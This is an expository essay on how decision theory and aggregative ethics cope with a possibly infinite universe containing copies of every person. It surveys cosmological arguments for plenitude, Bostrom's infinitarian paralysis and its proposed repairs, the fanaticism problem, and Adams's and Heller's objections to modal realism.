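# Decision making when the universe may contain copies of everything

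## Why the universe might contain copies of everything

Several theories in modern physics describe a universe so large that every physically possible kind of local event happens somewhere in it. Such a universe, or "big world", would contain copies of each person on Earth, identical or nearly identical to that person up to the moment of some choice. For almost any decision a person in a big world makes, some copy decides otherwise, so philosophers and decision theorists ask what that person has reason to do.

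Knutzen's *Every History* describes a simple case. Ayumi needs help, and you can either help her with little sacrifice or walk on. You help her, but far away a copy of you, with your memories and character, walks past a copy of Ayumi. Ayumi is better off because you helped, yet the universe contains both a copy of you who helps and one who refuses, as it would have if you had walked on.

The case for copies rests on plenitude, the claim that every physically possible finite history actually occurs somewhere. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin qualify this claim in two ways in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. First, "possible" means possible under the laws of physics, so no region has a history that violates the conservation of energy or electric charge. (The philosopher David Lewis's modal realism goes much further, holding that every possible world exists, whatever its laws.)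 Second, the claim concerns types of people rather than individuals, so anything that can happen to you happens to some duplicate of you, but not necessarily to you.

### The argument for plenitude

The argument for copies works only if there are infinitely many regions, only a finite number of histories can unfold in each, starting conditions vary at random from region to region, and each of those histories has a chance above zero.

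The observable universe is the part of space from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, puts the radius of this sphere at about 4 × 10^26 metres. If space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, there are infinitely many spheres of this size that contain matter. In an "island" universe, with one clump of matter in an endless void, nearly every such sphere would be empty. Galaxy surveys are evidence against an island universe. Tegmark reports that the mass inside a sphere of radius 10^25 metres varies by only about 1 per cent from place to place.

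The argument that the number of possible histories is finite depends on quantum mechanics. If we divide a region into small cells and a stretch of time into short steps, a history is a record of what each cell holds at each step. In classical physics the cells could shrink without limit, so there would be infinitely many histories. Quantum mechanics sets a limit because two histories that differ too little interfere with each other, as waves do, and histories that interfere are not separate alternatives. In *Many worlds in one*, Garriga and Vilenkin calculate that N_c cells with N_b distinguishable values per cell give N_b^(N_c) histories. For one observable universe, from the time when it first became transparent to light until today, the natural logarithm of that number is at most about 10^244, or less than 10^150 if the cells are the size of an atom. The number of histories is therefore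 enormous but finite, though Garriga and Vilenkin describe the argument as "far from being a rigorous proof".

On the usual view, random quantum fluctuations in the very early universe set the starting conditions. Tegmark describes the result as ergodic, meaning that sampling many regions of one universe gives the same spread of outcomes as rerunning a single region many times. Neighbouring regions are not quite independent, so Garriga and Vilenkin pick regions far apart.

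The rest is arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a certain history unfolds in any one region, and n the number of independent regions. The history misses one region with probability 1 − p and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which tends to 1 as n grows, for any p above zero. With p at one in a million, a million regions give a chance of about 63 per cent, and ten million regions give 99.995 per cent. With infinitely many regions the history happens infinitely often, with probability 1. (That is a hair short of logical necessity. An infinite universe could in principle contain the history only a few times, but the probability of this is zero.)

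This formula assumes that the regions are independent and that p is the same for each. If every region had the same pattern, a billion regions would be no more likely to contain a match than one. If p halved from each region to the next, the chance of no match would stay above zero even with infinitely many regions. The universe need not be infinite, as long as n is many times larger than 1/p.

Tegmark estimates that the nearest observable universe identical to ours should be about 10^(10^115) metres away. He starts from the number of protons that could fit into an observable universe no hotter than 100 million degrees, about 10^115, and treats each slot as either full or empty. That gives 2^(10^115) possible arrangements, or roughly 10^(10^115), so a match should turn up after searching about that many volumes. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the distance is the cube root of this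 number, which is still roughly 10^(10^115). By the same method, a sphere 100 light-years in radius should repeat within about 10^(10^91) metres, and a single person within about 10^(10^29) metres. That last figure is a one followed by 10^29 zeros, while the distance in metres to the edge of the observable universe has only 27 digits. Tegmark calls the estimate crude and expects the nearest copy of a person to be much closer, because planet formation and evolution make people more likely than they would be if atoms were arranged at random.

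### Objections to the count of histories

In *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013) argue that no one has shown the number of possible histories to be finite. One argument they criticize, published by George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit in 1979, uses classical physics and assumes that space is infinite and evenly filled. Soler Gil and Alfonseca point out that quantities in classical physics vary smoothly, so there are more possible histories than planets, even if there are infinitely many planets, and each planet could have a different history.

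This is a fair point against exact repetition. Near repetition is harder to rule out, and it is all that the case of Ayumi requires, as Knutzen notes. Soler Gil and Alfonseca try to rule it out too, arguing that the histories close to ours fill a finite volume in an infinite space of possibilities, so the chance of getting one of them is zero. But this treats every part of an infinite space as equally likely, which no probability distribution can do. If physical conditions cluster around some values, as the measured ones do, histories close to ours can have a small positive chance.

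One objection to the quantum version is that energy may have been infinite at the Big Bang, and another is that an expanding universe may keep adding distinguishable states. Garriga and Vilenkin reduce these problems by considering only the period from a later time, when the region was nearly featureless, to the present. Gravity is still a difficulty because it allows matter to become arbitrarily dense, for example inside black holes. Garriga and Vilenkin treat all densities above a threshold as the same, on the ground that no observer could tell them apart, which is a reasonable convention but not a derivation.

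Another doubt is that random starting conditions might leave gaps between the histories that occur. The closest thing to Earth might then be a planet where complex animals never appeared, and nobody would have a copy who chooses differently. Knutzen replies that something would have to sort particles to prevent near-matches that diverge at a human decision, and that we have no reason to believe such a mechanism exists. Knutzen does allow that some options are not real possibilities for a given agent. For example, a person of a certain character might never walk past Ayumi, in which case none of that person's copies would either.

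### Routes to a big world

The simplest way the universe could contain copies of everything is for space to be infinite, which is the case Ellis and Brundrit considered. In the simplest cosmological models, space is infinite if it does not curve back on itself, and the argument above then applies unchanged.

The second argument for an infinite universe comes from inflation, a hypothetical burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, driven by an unstable, high-energy state of empty space. This state decays at random times in different places, and a hot Big Bang begins wherever it decays. In most models, the part that has not yet decayed expands faster than it decays, so inflation ends locally but always continues somewhere. This is called eternal inflation. In the 1999 talk *Eternal Inflation*, Guth argues that essentially all models of inflation behave this way and produce an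 infinite number of "pocket universes".

Garriga and Vilenkin add that a single pocket is enough, because each is infinite to the people inside it. This can be true even if the whole universe started out finite, because the size of a pocket depends on what counts as "now". People inside a pocket measure time from their own Big Bang, and the surface on which that time is the same everywhere is infinite, even if dividing the same spacetime by an outside clock would give finite slices.

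They also call the other regions "unquestionably real". That goes too far, since the case for them depends on eternal inflation, which nobody has observed. *A small Universe* (2023) develops a finite alternative. One motive it gives is that physicists struggle to assign probabilities when every permitted event occurs infinitely often.

The third route is the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett and does not require a large space. On this reading, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. The version of you who walks past Ayumi would be in another branch rather than far away. Branches share a single past until they split, whereas distant copies have separate pasts that happen to match. Branches also have unequal weights, which matters for how to count them. Knobe and colleagues note that physicists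 still dispute whether the other branches exist, but that the argument from infinite space does not depend on the answer, because if the branches are real, each one contains infinitely many regions.

### What measurements show about the size of space

Cosmologists describe the curvature of space with a number, Ω_K. Space is flat if Ω_K is zero, open (curved like a saddle) if it is positive, and closed (curved like the surface of a ball) if it is negative. In the simplest models, closed space is finite, and flat or open space is infinite.

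The most precise measurements of the curvature of space combine the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, with galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, or DESI. Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025), in *It's All 0k*, examine the DESI collaboration's result of 0.0023 ± 0.0011, which is about two standard errors from flat, on the open side. This hint of curvature arises because the two kinds of data disagree slightly if space is flat, and a little curvature is one of several ways to reconcile them. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, find that a new DESI measurement, based on light absorbed by distant hydrogen, reduces the disagreement from 2.4 standard errors to 2.2.

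The hint depends on which data are combined and how they are analysed. In *SPT-3G D1* (2025), which reports observations from the South Pole Telescope, the microwave background alone gives −0.0085 ± 0.0048, on the closed side, and adding DESI moves the value to 0.0027 ± 0.0012. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) gives a departure from flatness of about 2.4 standard errors, but a different statistical treatment of the same microwave background data reduces it to below two.

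*Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) compares the distances of supernovae with the rate of cosmic expansion, without using the microwave background. Its three main values for the curvature run from 0.22 to 0.33, each with an error of 0.10 to 0.15, and all favor an open universe. Dropping the nearer supernovae moves one of the three samples to the closed side. A curvature of 0.2 would also contradict the 0.002 from DESI and the microwave background, so the two methods agree on the sign of the curvature but not its size. Space is flat or very close to it, and if it is curved, nobody yet knows whether it is open or closed.

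Chen and Zaldarriaga explain that a confirmed open curvature of this size would rule out the "slow-roll" kind of eternal inflation, but not versions in which new universes form as bubbles.

No value of Ω_K would settle whether space is infinite. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) calls the belief that it could a long-standing misconception. Flat space can be finite if it joins up with itself, like the screen in video games where a character leaves on the right and re-enters on the left, and open space can do the same. Light in such a universe could circle round and reach us from several directions, leaving matching circles of hot and cold spots in the microwave background. Searches have found no such circles, so in our neighbourhood the shortest trip around the universe must be at least about 98.5 per cent of the diameter of the sphere from which the microwave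 background reaches us. But the searches exclude only some shapes and sizes. The repeated images in a universe like this, which Copi and colleagues call "clones", show one person seen along several paths. That person makes only one choice, so clones are not copies in the sense of the Ayumi case.

In *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?*, a reply to Tegmark, Scott and Zibin deny that observation could ever establish the premise that space is infinite. Using data available in 2006, they calculated with 95 per cent confidence that space, if closed, holds at least 21 volumes the size of the observable universe. Random variations in the density of matter limit the precision of any curvature measurement to about one part in 100,000. Unless space is measurably open, even perfect instruments could therefore never show that there are more than about 100,000 such volumes, which is far below 10^(10^115).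 The case for copies therefore rests on theory, mostly inflation, and on the assumption that space continues beyond the horizon much as it does within it.

Some critics reject actual infinities on principle. *Multiverses and Cosmology* argues that infinity is unbounded and never complete, so no completed infinite collection of physical things can exist. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* makes the milder claim that "space extends forever" is untestable. Grilo (2022), in *Why I am happy to reject the possibility of infinite worlds*, argues that instruments have finite range and precision, so a universe with extremely small but nonzero curvature fits every measurement just as well as a flat one.

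Grilo is right about the measurements, but they fit an infinite universe equally well, so they give no reason to be certain that the universe is finite. A finite universe could also be big enough to contain copies. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a work on decision theory, mentions that the physicist Don Page extrapolated from one model of inflation to a universe of at least 10^(10^(10^122)) volumes, though he did not fully endorse this. This finite number is far larger than Garriga and Vilenkin's count of possible histories. According to the same work, no cosmologist is known to have proposed an upper limit on the universe's size.

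### Copies in simulations

Copies might also exist inside computers. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three statements is true: almost no civilisations at our stage develop the power to simulate whole populations of minds; almost none of those that develop it use it to simulate people like their ancestors; or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations gain this power and run an average of N simulated histories each, with as many people in each simulation as in a real history. Simulated people then make up fN/(fN + 1) of all people with experiences like ours. If one civilisation in a hundred gains the power and those that do run a million simulated histories on average, the share is 99.99 per cent. The argument assumes that simulated minds have experiences, which some philosophers reject.

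Simulation does not produce copies of everything, because whoever owns the computers decides what to run, and finite computers run a finite number of histories. There might be a million copies of the afternoon you met Ayumi and none of most other afternoons. Nothing guarantees that you walk on in any of those million copies.

### Existence, frequency and location

Talk of "everything happening" mixes up three claims. The first is that an event of some kind happens somewhere, such as a copy of you helping a copy of Ayumi. The second is about how often it happens, such as Knutzen's supposition that copies of you help in two cases out of three. The third is about where it happens, for example that this Ayumi, on this street, gets help.

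In an infinite universe, infinitely many copies help and infinitely many do not, so the frequency of helping cannot be found by dividing one number by the other. Knobe and colleagues instead define the frequency as the value that the share of copies who help within a finite sphere approaches as the sphere grows. They argue that this value equals the probability that quantum mechanics assigns to the outcome.

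Whether an event happens somewhere doesn't determine how often it happens. An event that happened at only ten places in an infinite universe would have a frequency of zero. If you learn that the universe is infinite, you learn that lightning is about to strike some copy of you who is reading this same sentence. This gives you no new reason to go indoors, because the frequency of lightning hasn't changed. Your own act determines only what happens at your location. In a sphere with N copies of you, changing one decision changes the share of copies who help by 1/N, which approaches zero as the sphere grows.

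Which of these claims matters depends on how one values outcomes. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) uses "aggregationism" for the idea that a world's value is something like the sum of the values of its parts, such as experiences, lives or societies. The best-known aggregative view is classical utilitarianism, which adds up pleasure and subtracts pain. Many non-utilitarians accept part of it when they judge that saving five lives is better than saving one.

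Agents rarely know what their acts will lead to, so an aggregative view also needs a rule for uncertainty. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of saving ten people or nobody has an expected value of five lives, so it ranks above saving four for certain. In a finite universe, aggregation and expected value explain why you should help Ayumi, because her welfare is part of the total and helping her makes the total larger.

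## How infinite totals make every act seem equal

In an infinite universe, this reason for helping Ayumi seems to disappear. Her welfare is still part of the total, but the total is infinite with or without it. On an aggregative view, no act changes the value of an infinite world, so all acts are equally good, and preventing a genocide would be no better than committing one. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis".

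On an aggregative view, what matters is how much an act adds to the total, and that amount is the same in any finite universe, however large. The trouble is therefore not that one person's acts are a small part of a large whole. Suppose a hundred thousand other planets have had genocides as terrible as those on Earth. Earth's genocides would then be a tiny share of all the suffering there has ever been, but they would have ruined just as many lives as if Earth were the only inhabited planet.

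### Why adding to an infinite total changes nothing

Bostrom states the problem for worlds he calls "canonically infinite". For some fixed value ε greater than zero, such a world contains infinitely many things worth at least ε each and infinitely many others worth −ε or less each. These things may be experiences, lives, friendships or whole societies. The definition needs a fixed ε because infinitely many goods can have a finite total if their values shrink fast enough, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to only 2. If every good is worth at least ε, the first n are together worth at least nε, which exceeds any limit once n is large enough.

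An infinite universe with matter spread throughout would almost certainly be canonically infinite, because it would contain infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones.

The standard way to add up infinitely many equal values is cardinal arithmetic, in which two collections are the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. Imagine an endless row of happy people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and put one more happy person at the front. Now pair the new row with the old one: the newcomer goes with person 1, person 1 with person 2, person 2 with person 3, and so on. Everyone has a partner, so the two rows are the same size. In symbols,

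ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀

where ℵ₀ ("aleph-null") is the size of the set of whole numbers. The same method works for a million newcomers, or for a million people leaving. *Surreal Decisions* (2021), a paper on infinite values in decision theory, calls this the absorption property.

Some infinite improvements vanish as well. If everyone in the row has a welfare of 1 and you raise them all to 2, the total is still ℵ₀. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, compares the ordinary sum to a camera pointed at a scene so bright that the whole picture comes out pure white. The differences are there, but the number system has only one value for everything infinite. (Ord's remedy is a richer system, the hyperreal numbers.)

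If the world contains infinite good and infinite bad, its net value is undefined. Suppose each good thing is worth 1 and each bad thing −1, with infinitely many of both. Bostrom adds them up in two ways. If each group has two goods and one bad, the sum is (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + …, so each group adds 1 and the total grows without limit. If each group has one good and two bads, each group adds −1 and the total falls without limit. Both methods count every good and every bad exactly once, so there is no reason to prefer either result.

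If two worlds have undefined values, the theory doesn't rank them at all, which is different from ranking them as equally good. But in either case, the theory gives no reason to help Ayumi rather than walk on.

### Why a small chance of an infinite world is enough

It might seem that we could ignore the problem until cosmologists find out whether the universe is infinite. The rule of maximizing expected value rules this out. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that the universe is finite. If it is, it contains an amount of good V, and helping Ayumi adds 10 units. The expected amount of good is then

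0.99 × (V + 10) + 0.01 × ∞ if you help, and

0.99 × V + 0.01 × ∞ if you walk on.

The expected amount of good is infinite whichever act you choose, even if the chance of an infinite universe is only one in a trillion. The expected amount of bad is infinite too, so the expected net value is undefined. *Surreal Decisions* gives the example of a coin toss that brings infinite good on heads and infinite harm on tails. Standard expected value theory can't be used to decide whether to accept the toss, even if the coin is heavily biased towards heads.

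You could avoid this problem only by giving canonically infinite worlds a probability of exactly zero, which no measurement of the curvature of space could justify. Bostrom concludes that we should reject any moral theory that fails if our best current guesses about the cosmos are right.

The problem resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal life in heaven is worth any sacrifice on Earth. An easy reply to Pascal is that you don't want heaven infinitely much, and your refusal to give up everything for a tiny chance of it is evidence of this. That reply isn't available to someone with an aggregative view of ethics, who holds that the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it. If infinitely many lives are each worth at least some fixed positive amount, the sum is infinite, whatever anyone wants.

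### Which moral theories are affected

The problem is most obvious for classical utilitarianism, which judges worlds by their total welfare, but judging them by their average welfare does not avoid it. If you raise one person's welfare by 10 units in a population of N, the average rises by 10/N, which approaches zero as N grows. Theories that combine the total and the average also fail, because in an infinite population neither changes. Prioritarian views give extra weight to the welfare of the worst off, but a finite gain multiplied by a finite weight is still finite, so it does not change an infinite total.

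Bostrom extends the argument to the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that a whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts. If the wholes are societies or planets, there are infinitely many of them. If the only whole that counts is the universe, it is unclear how anyone could change its value by altering so small a part.

Many people who are not utilitarians think that we should keep our promises, respect rights, look after our families and, within those limits, do as much good as we can. In a canonically infinite world, the last of these duties would no longer guide our choices. A rule against killing would still forbid genocide. But if you were choosing between two charities, and neither choice broke a promise or violated a right, it would no longer matter that one saves a thousand times as many lives as the other.

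### The four parts of an aggregative theory

To sort the possible repairs, Bostrom divides an aggregative theory that judges acts by their consequences into four parts.

| Part | What it settles | Standard version | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value rule | Which things have value, and how much | Differs between theories | None that helps |
| Domain rule | Which of those things count | Everything in the universe | Discount distant things; count only what the act causes |
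| Aggregation rule | How their values combine | Cardinal sum | Rank worlds by where they differ; value density; hyperreal numbers |
| Selection rule | Which acts are right | Highest expected value | Leave choice to decision theory; extended decision rule; infinity shades; class action |

Changing the value rule doesn't help, because any plausible kind of good, whether pleasure, knowledge or friendship, occurs infinitely often in a canonically infinite world. Repairs therefore have to change one or more of the other three parts. Changes to the aggregation rule replace ordinary addition, for instance with an average per region of space and time (value density). "Class action", which judges the combined effect of all one's copies, also needs such a change, because the cardinal sum stays undefined even when infinitely many copies act together. The remaining repairs keep ordinary addition.

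Bostrom sets four tests for a repair. It must end the paralysis, and it must not let tiny chances of infinite value override everything else. It should also keep the ideas that made aggregation attractive and avoid distorting ordinary decisions. Philosophers differ on how strictly to apply these tests. Some reject a theory if it gives a terrible answer in any conceivable case, while others require good answers only in cases that people are likely to meet. The unrepaired theory fails even the lenient standard, since everyone who makes a choice should give an infinite universe some probability.

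### Counting only part of the universe

One way to change the domain rule is to give things less weight the further away they are. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who pointed out that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts at a rate of "n percent per yard". Discounting also fails to guarantee a finite total. If the weight halves with each step away from you but the value doubles, every step contributes the same amount and the sum is still infinite. To rule this out, you would have to give no weight to anything beyond some distance, so people who lived there would not count.

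Under a related proposal, each additional unit of good adds less value the more good the world already contains, so the total value never exceeds a fixed limit. An infinite world then has a finite value, but no act can change it, because the amounts of good and bad that determine it are already infinite.

The more promising change is to count only what an act causes, in the spirit of causal decision theory. Bostrom imagines an endless line of people whose welfare alternates between 1 and −1. You can raise one person from 1 to 2. The line's total welfare is undefined either way, but you would add exactly 1, so by this rule you should do it.

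Physics seems to support this approach. If nothing travels faster than light, your acts can affect only your future light cone, the region that a signal leaving now could reach. Current cosmology suggests that this region contains a finite number of people. The expansion of space may cut us off from all but a small part of the universe within a few billion years.

This rule poses a problem for anyone who thinks acts are right because they make the world better. Under the rule, one should help the person in the line even though the world as a whole will be no better for it. Bostrom considers this a real drawback, but one that we might be willing to accept.

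The more serious difficulty is that current physics may be wrong. Some influences might travel faster than light, or time might run in endless cycles, with the effects of an act continuing through all of them. If you give any nonzero probability to cases in which your act affects infinitely many people, each by at least some fixed amount, then the expected value of what you cause is undefined too. Restricting the rule to your future light cone doesn't solve this, because in an endlessly cycling universe that cone could contain infinitely many people. The restricted rule would also ignore any harm people did outside their light cones if they learned to send influences faster than light.

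The causal rule does deal with the problem of copies. Infinitely many happy and unhappy strangers whom you can't affect no longer prevent you from comparing your options. But your acts might still have infinite effects, and that possibility would trouble an expected value maximizer even in a universe that was finite at the start. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) similarly argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the part we can affect existed, provided that this part is finite. They also argue that unlikely scenarios with infinite effects create "substantial unresolved problems".

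### Letting finite worlds break the tie

Another way out is to drop the selection rule and define the right act as whichever one in fact leads to the best world, leaving people to work out how to choose under uncertainty. This definition can't guide anyone who doesn't already know how things will turn out. It also gives odd verdicts on acts that succeed or fail by luck. Bostrom describes a would-be murderer who shoots a man in the chest, where the bullet happens to destroy a tumour that would soon have killed him. The victim is better off, but almost everyone would say the shooting was wrong, and the natural explanation is that its expected consequences were terrible.

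A better idea starts from the fact that the universe might be finite after all. If nothing you do matters in an infinite universe, but helping Ayumi is better in a finite one, then helping is never worse than walking on and is sometimes better. Bostrom turns this reasoning into the "extended decision rule", which has two steps:

1. For each act, take the probability that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad, given that you do it. Subtract the probability that the world contains infinite bad and at most finite good. Keep only the acts for which the result is highest.
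2. If more than one act is left, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

Canonically infinite worlds contain infinite amounts of both good and bad, so they count in neither step. If helping Ayumi and walking on tie in step 1, step 2 favours helping, even if you think the chance that the universe is finite is only one in a billion.

This justification is strange. As evidence for an infinite universe accumulated, the case against genocide would depend on an ever smaller chance that the evidence was misleading. The rule would still give the right answer, but few people believe genocide is wrong for that kind of reason.

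### Fanaticism

Step 1 creates a worse problem, because any difference in the chance of an infinite good, however small, takes priority over everything in step 2. Suppose an act would certainly destroy a million species like ours, but would raise the chance of an infinite good by less than a trillionth without changing the chance of an infinite bad. The rule requires you to do it. Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem. In ordinary life, people would also have to spend their time on questions such as whether some deity might give infinite rewards for odd behaviour.

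Tiny chances of very large finite goods raise a similar worry, but in those cases the size of the chance still matters. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people saves a thousand lives in expectation, so it isn't worth sacrificing two thousand. No such calculation limits how much you should give up for a chance of infinite good, so to reject that gamble you would have to show that the chance is zero.

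Kowalczyk explains in *Saving Fanaticism* that many philosophers now use "fanaticism" for the claim that, for any sure good and any chance above zero, some finite good is so large that that chance of getting it is better than the sure good. There are serious arguments for this claim. Kowalczyk asks us to imagine the captain of a rescue boat who has time to reach only one of two islands before a volcano destroys both. The captain can certainly reach the small island, which has one person on it. The large island has four people, but the chance of reaching it is one in three.

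Suppose that the captain knows who the five people are but not who is on which island. Each has a one-in-five chance of being on the small island, and so a 3/15 chance of survival if the boat goes there. Each has a four-in-five chance of being on the large island, and so a 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15, chance of survival if the boat heads there. The large island is better for all of them. Now suppose that the captain does know who is where. It shouldn't matter which particular people are saved, so the large island is still the better choice. The same argument works with n people on the small island, m on the large one and a chance p of reaching the large one. Everyone has a better chance if the boat heads for the large island whenever pm is greater than n. However small p is, a large enough m will make this true.

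Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give another reason to doubt that fanaticism is easy to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the number of years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10^21.

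Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unwelcome implications. A "reckless" theory implies that the whole series of trades is worth making. A "timid" theory implies that at some point even an enormous gain does not justify a tiny increase in risk. Any other theory implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism, as timid theories do, makes the ranking of our options depend on remote events that we can't affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt.

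These arguments make both finite and infinite fanaticism harder to dismiss. If some finite prize is so large that a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is better than a guaranteed good, then the same chance of an infinite prize, presumably at least as valuable, should be better too. Beckstead and Thomas therefore argue that reckless theories are "infinity-obsessed". The rivals of the extended decision rule have problems too, but I would not say the rule survives the objection, because it is still very hard to accept destroying a million species for almost no chance of success.

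### Whether infinite prospects cancel out

Defenders of the extended decision rule can reply that the strange scenarios balance out. For every deity who would reward cruelty with infinite good, we can imagine an equally likely one who would punish it with infinite harm. If all such possibilities cancel, step 1 ends in a tie and the choice depends on ordinary finite considerations.

Bostrom answers that the probabilities people give to far-fetched scenarios would have to cancel exactly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". These probabilities depend on loose analogies, the opinions of authorities and passing hunches, so it would be almost miraculous if they balanced perfectly. If they don't, the reply makes matters worse, because a hunch that tips the balance by one part in 10^20 would justify any finite sacrifice.

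The problem is worse because nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely. Kowalczyk points out that in a finite case, a small margin of error can make us unsure whether a gamble is worthwhile. If an expert puts the chance of saving 100 quadrillion people at 1 in 80 quadrillion, an error of 1 in 100 quadrillion either way means that the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. With an infinite prize, all that matters is which act has the better chance of winning it. Someone who can't tell which act that is can't apply the rule, and can't treat the acts as tied either.

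The opposite reply is that infinite prospects favour some acts, mostly the ones we already think are right. Perhaps our descendants will discover how to create infinitely many people. Ending world hunger seems more likely than genocide to lead to a civilization that survives long enough to do this and uses the power well. The argument works even if such a discovery is unlikely, as long as decent behaviour makes a good outcome more likely than the alternatives do. Bostrom allows that the practical results might then be fairly moderate, with research into infinite prospects as a high priority. But this depends on an assumption about the world that could be false.

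### Ignoring infinite worlds

The crudest fix is to leave infinite possibilities out of the calculation, which Bostrom calls wearing "infinity shades". One version ignores every possibility below some probability threshold. But a threshold low enough to include nuclear accidents would also include an infinite universe, which is more probable than a meltdown at any particular reactor.

Another version ignores all worlds of infinite value, however probable they are. This gives sensible answers in most everyday cases, but Bostrom describes a case where it can go wrong. A research council can fund only one of two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to develop a theory on which the world is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge group a theory on which it is finite. Funding a true theory does more good than funding a false one, and the council thinks Oxford has the slightly stronger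 application.

If the council ignores infinite worlds, it considers only worlds in which the Oxford theory is false, so it funds Cambridge. It would do the same even if it were 99 per cent sure that Oxford was right. The extended decision rule can make this mistake too, because its second step assumes that the world is finite.

Adding the causal rule reduces the distortion. The council would then ignore only the cases in which its own decision had infinite effects. It could still count the finite benefits of funding a true theory in an infinite universe, so it would treat Oxford fairly. Combining the causal rule with the extended decision rule helps much less, because a tiny chance of causing an infinite good would still override everything else.

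Of the repairs that don't change how values are added, this combination of the causal rule and infinity shades gives the most sensible advice in ordinary cases. But it ignores infinite effects without a principled reason, and it would give the wrong answer to someone who had a real chance of sparing infinitely many people from suffering. Bostrom finds such problems in every repair he examines, including those that do change how values are added: "All the cures we have examined have serious side effects." In his view, whether an aggregative theory is worth accepting despite these problems depends on how good the alternatives are.

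Aggregation is safer in a limited role. A theory that forbids killing, lying and stealing, and requires us to do the most good only within those limits, would at least block the most violent forms of fanaticism. A health service that compares treatments by the years of healthy life they give its own patients doesn't face the problem at all, because it has a finite number of patients and can help or harm each of them only by a limited amount.

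## If everything happens somewhere, does it matter what happens here?

Infinitarian paralysis comes from adding up infinite amounts of value, so a better way of adding might avoid it. Another argument for indifference doesn't depend on adding up value. If every possible history happens whatever you do, your choice determines which of those histories is yours but can't change what reality contains.

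This argument began as an objection to Lewis's modal realism, in which the copies are in other possible worlds rather than in distant parts of ours. Lewis and his defenders gave several answers, but some of the best fail when the copies share a universe with us.

### Adams's objection to modal realism

Lewis proposed modal realism to explain what it is for something to be possible. On this account, "donkeys might have talked" is true because donkeys do talk in some other world, which is as real as ours. No signal can pass between worlds. The word "actual" works like "here", so the people in each world are right to call their own world the actual one. Nobody lives in more than one world, but other worlds contain people who closely resemble you. Lewis calls them your counterparts, and you might have done something if at least one of them does it.

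In 1974 the philosopher Robert Adams asked what would be wrong with bringing about evils if all possible worlds are real, since those evils will happen in other worlds anyway. Bricker (2014) sets out the reasoning. Whether you choose the act with the good outcome or the evil one, a counterpart no less real than you chooses the other, so the worlds taken together contain the same good and evil. A modal realist could accept this and give up on morality, but Lewis did not want to. He agreed that if modal realism forced us to revise our idea of ourselves as moral agents so fundamentally, we would have strong reason to reject it.

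Lewis (1986), in the section "A Road to Indifference?" of *On the Plurality of Worlds*, answers Adams partly with a point about desires. He thought it futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because it could not have been different, but you can sensibly want something for yourself. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, illustrates this with a lottery. Someone who wants to win knows that somebody else will win if they don't, but they still want to be the winner themselves.

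Lewis thought that morality works in much the same way. "Of course our moral aims are egocentric," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021). Nolan explains that Lewis used "egocentric" broadly enough to include concern for your family, your country or everyone on your planet. On Lewis's view, modal realism is a problem only for a very pure utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of good for everyone in every world, and he found that theory implausible anyway. He thought even an ethics limited to our own world was "far too universalistic", because it betrayed our attachments to particular people.

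Bricker describes a further reply for people who think that good and evil count equally wherever they occur. Someone who brings about evil is an evildoer, a causal source of evil, and there may be a moral reason not to be one even if the total never changes. Many moral views could accept this, but it doesn't help the pure utilitarian. The worlds contain the same evildoers whatever you do, so your reason not to be one of them must be a reason about you in particular. It is also a strange reason to put first, because someone rescuing a drowning child should be thinking mainly about the child, not about how to avoid being an evildoer.

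### Heller's drowning children

In 2003 the philosopher Mark Heller revived the objection with two stories, which Cresswell reproduces. In one, a child called Righty is drowning. Roz can easily row out and save her, and nobody else can, so Roz obviously must do it.

In the other case, there is also a child called Lefty, who is drowning on a distant planet where only Lisa can help. Roz and Lisa are in identical states of mind, and each woman's choice starts with the spin of an electron in her brain. The two electrons are linked so that they always end up with opposite spins. If Roz's electron goes up, she saves Righty and Lefty drowns. If it goes down, Righty drowns and Lisa saves Lefty. Exactly one child will live whatever Roz chooses, so Heller thinks Roz may have no clear duty to save Righty.

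Heller argues that modal realism puts every rescuer in this second situation, because some counterpart always does the opposite. But it is never permissible to let a child drown when you could easily save her, so he concludes that modal realism must be false.

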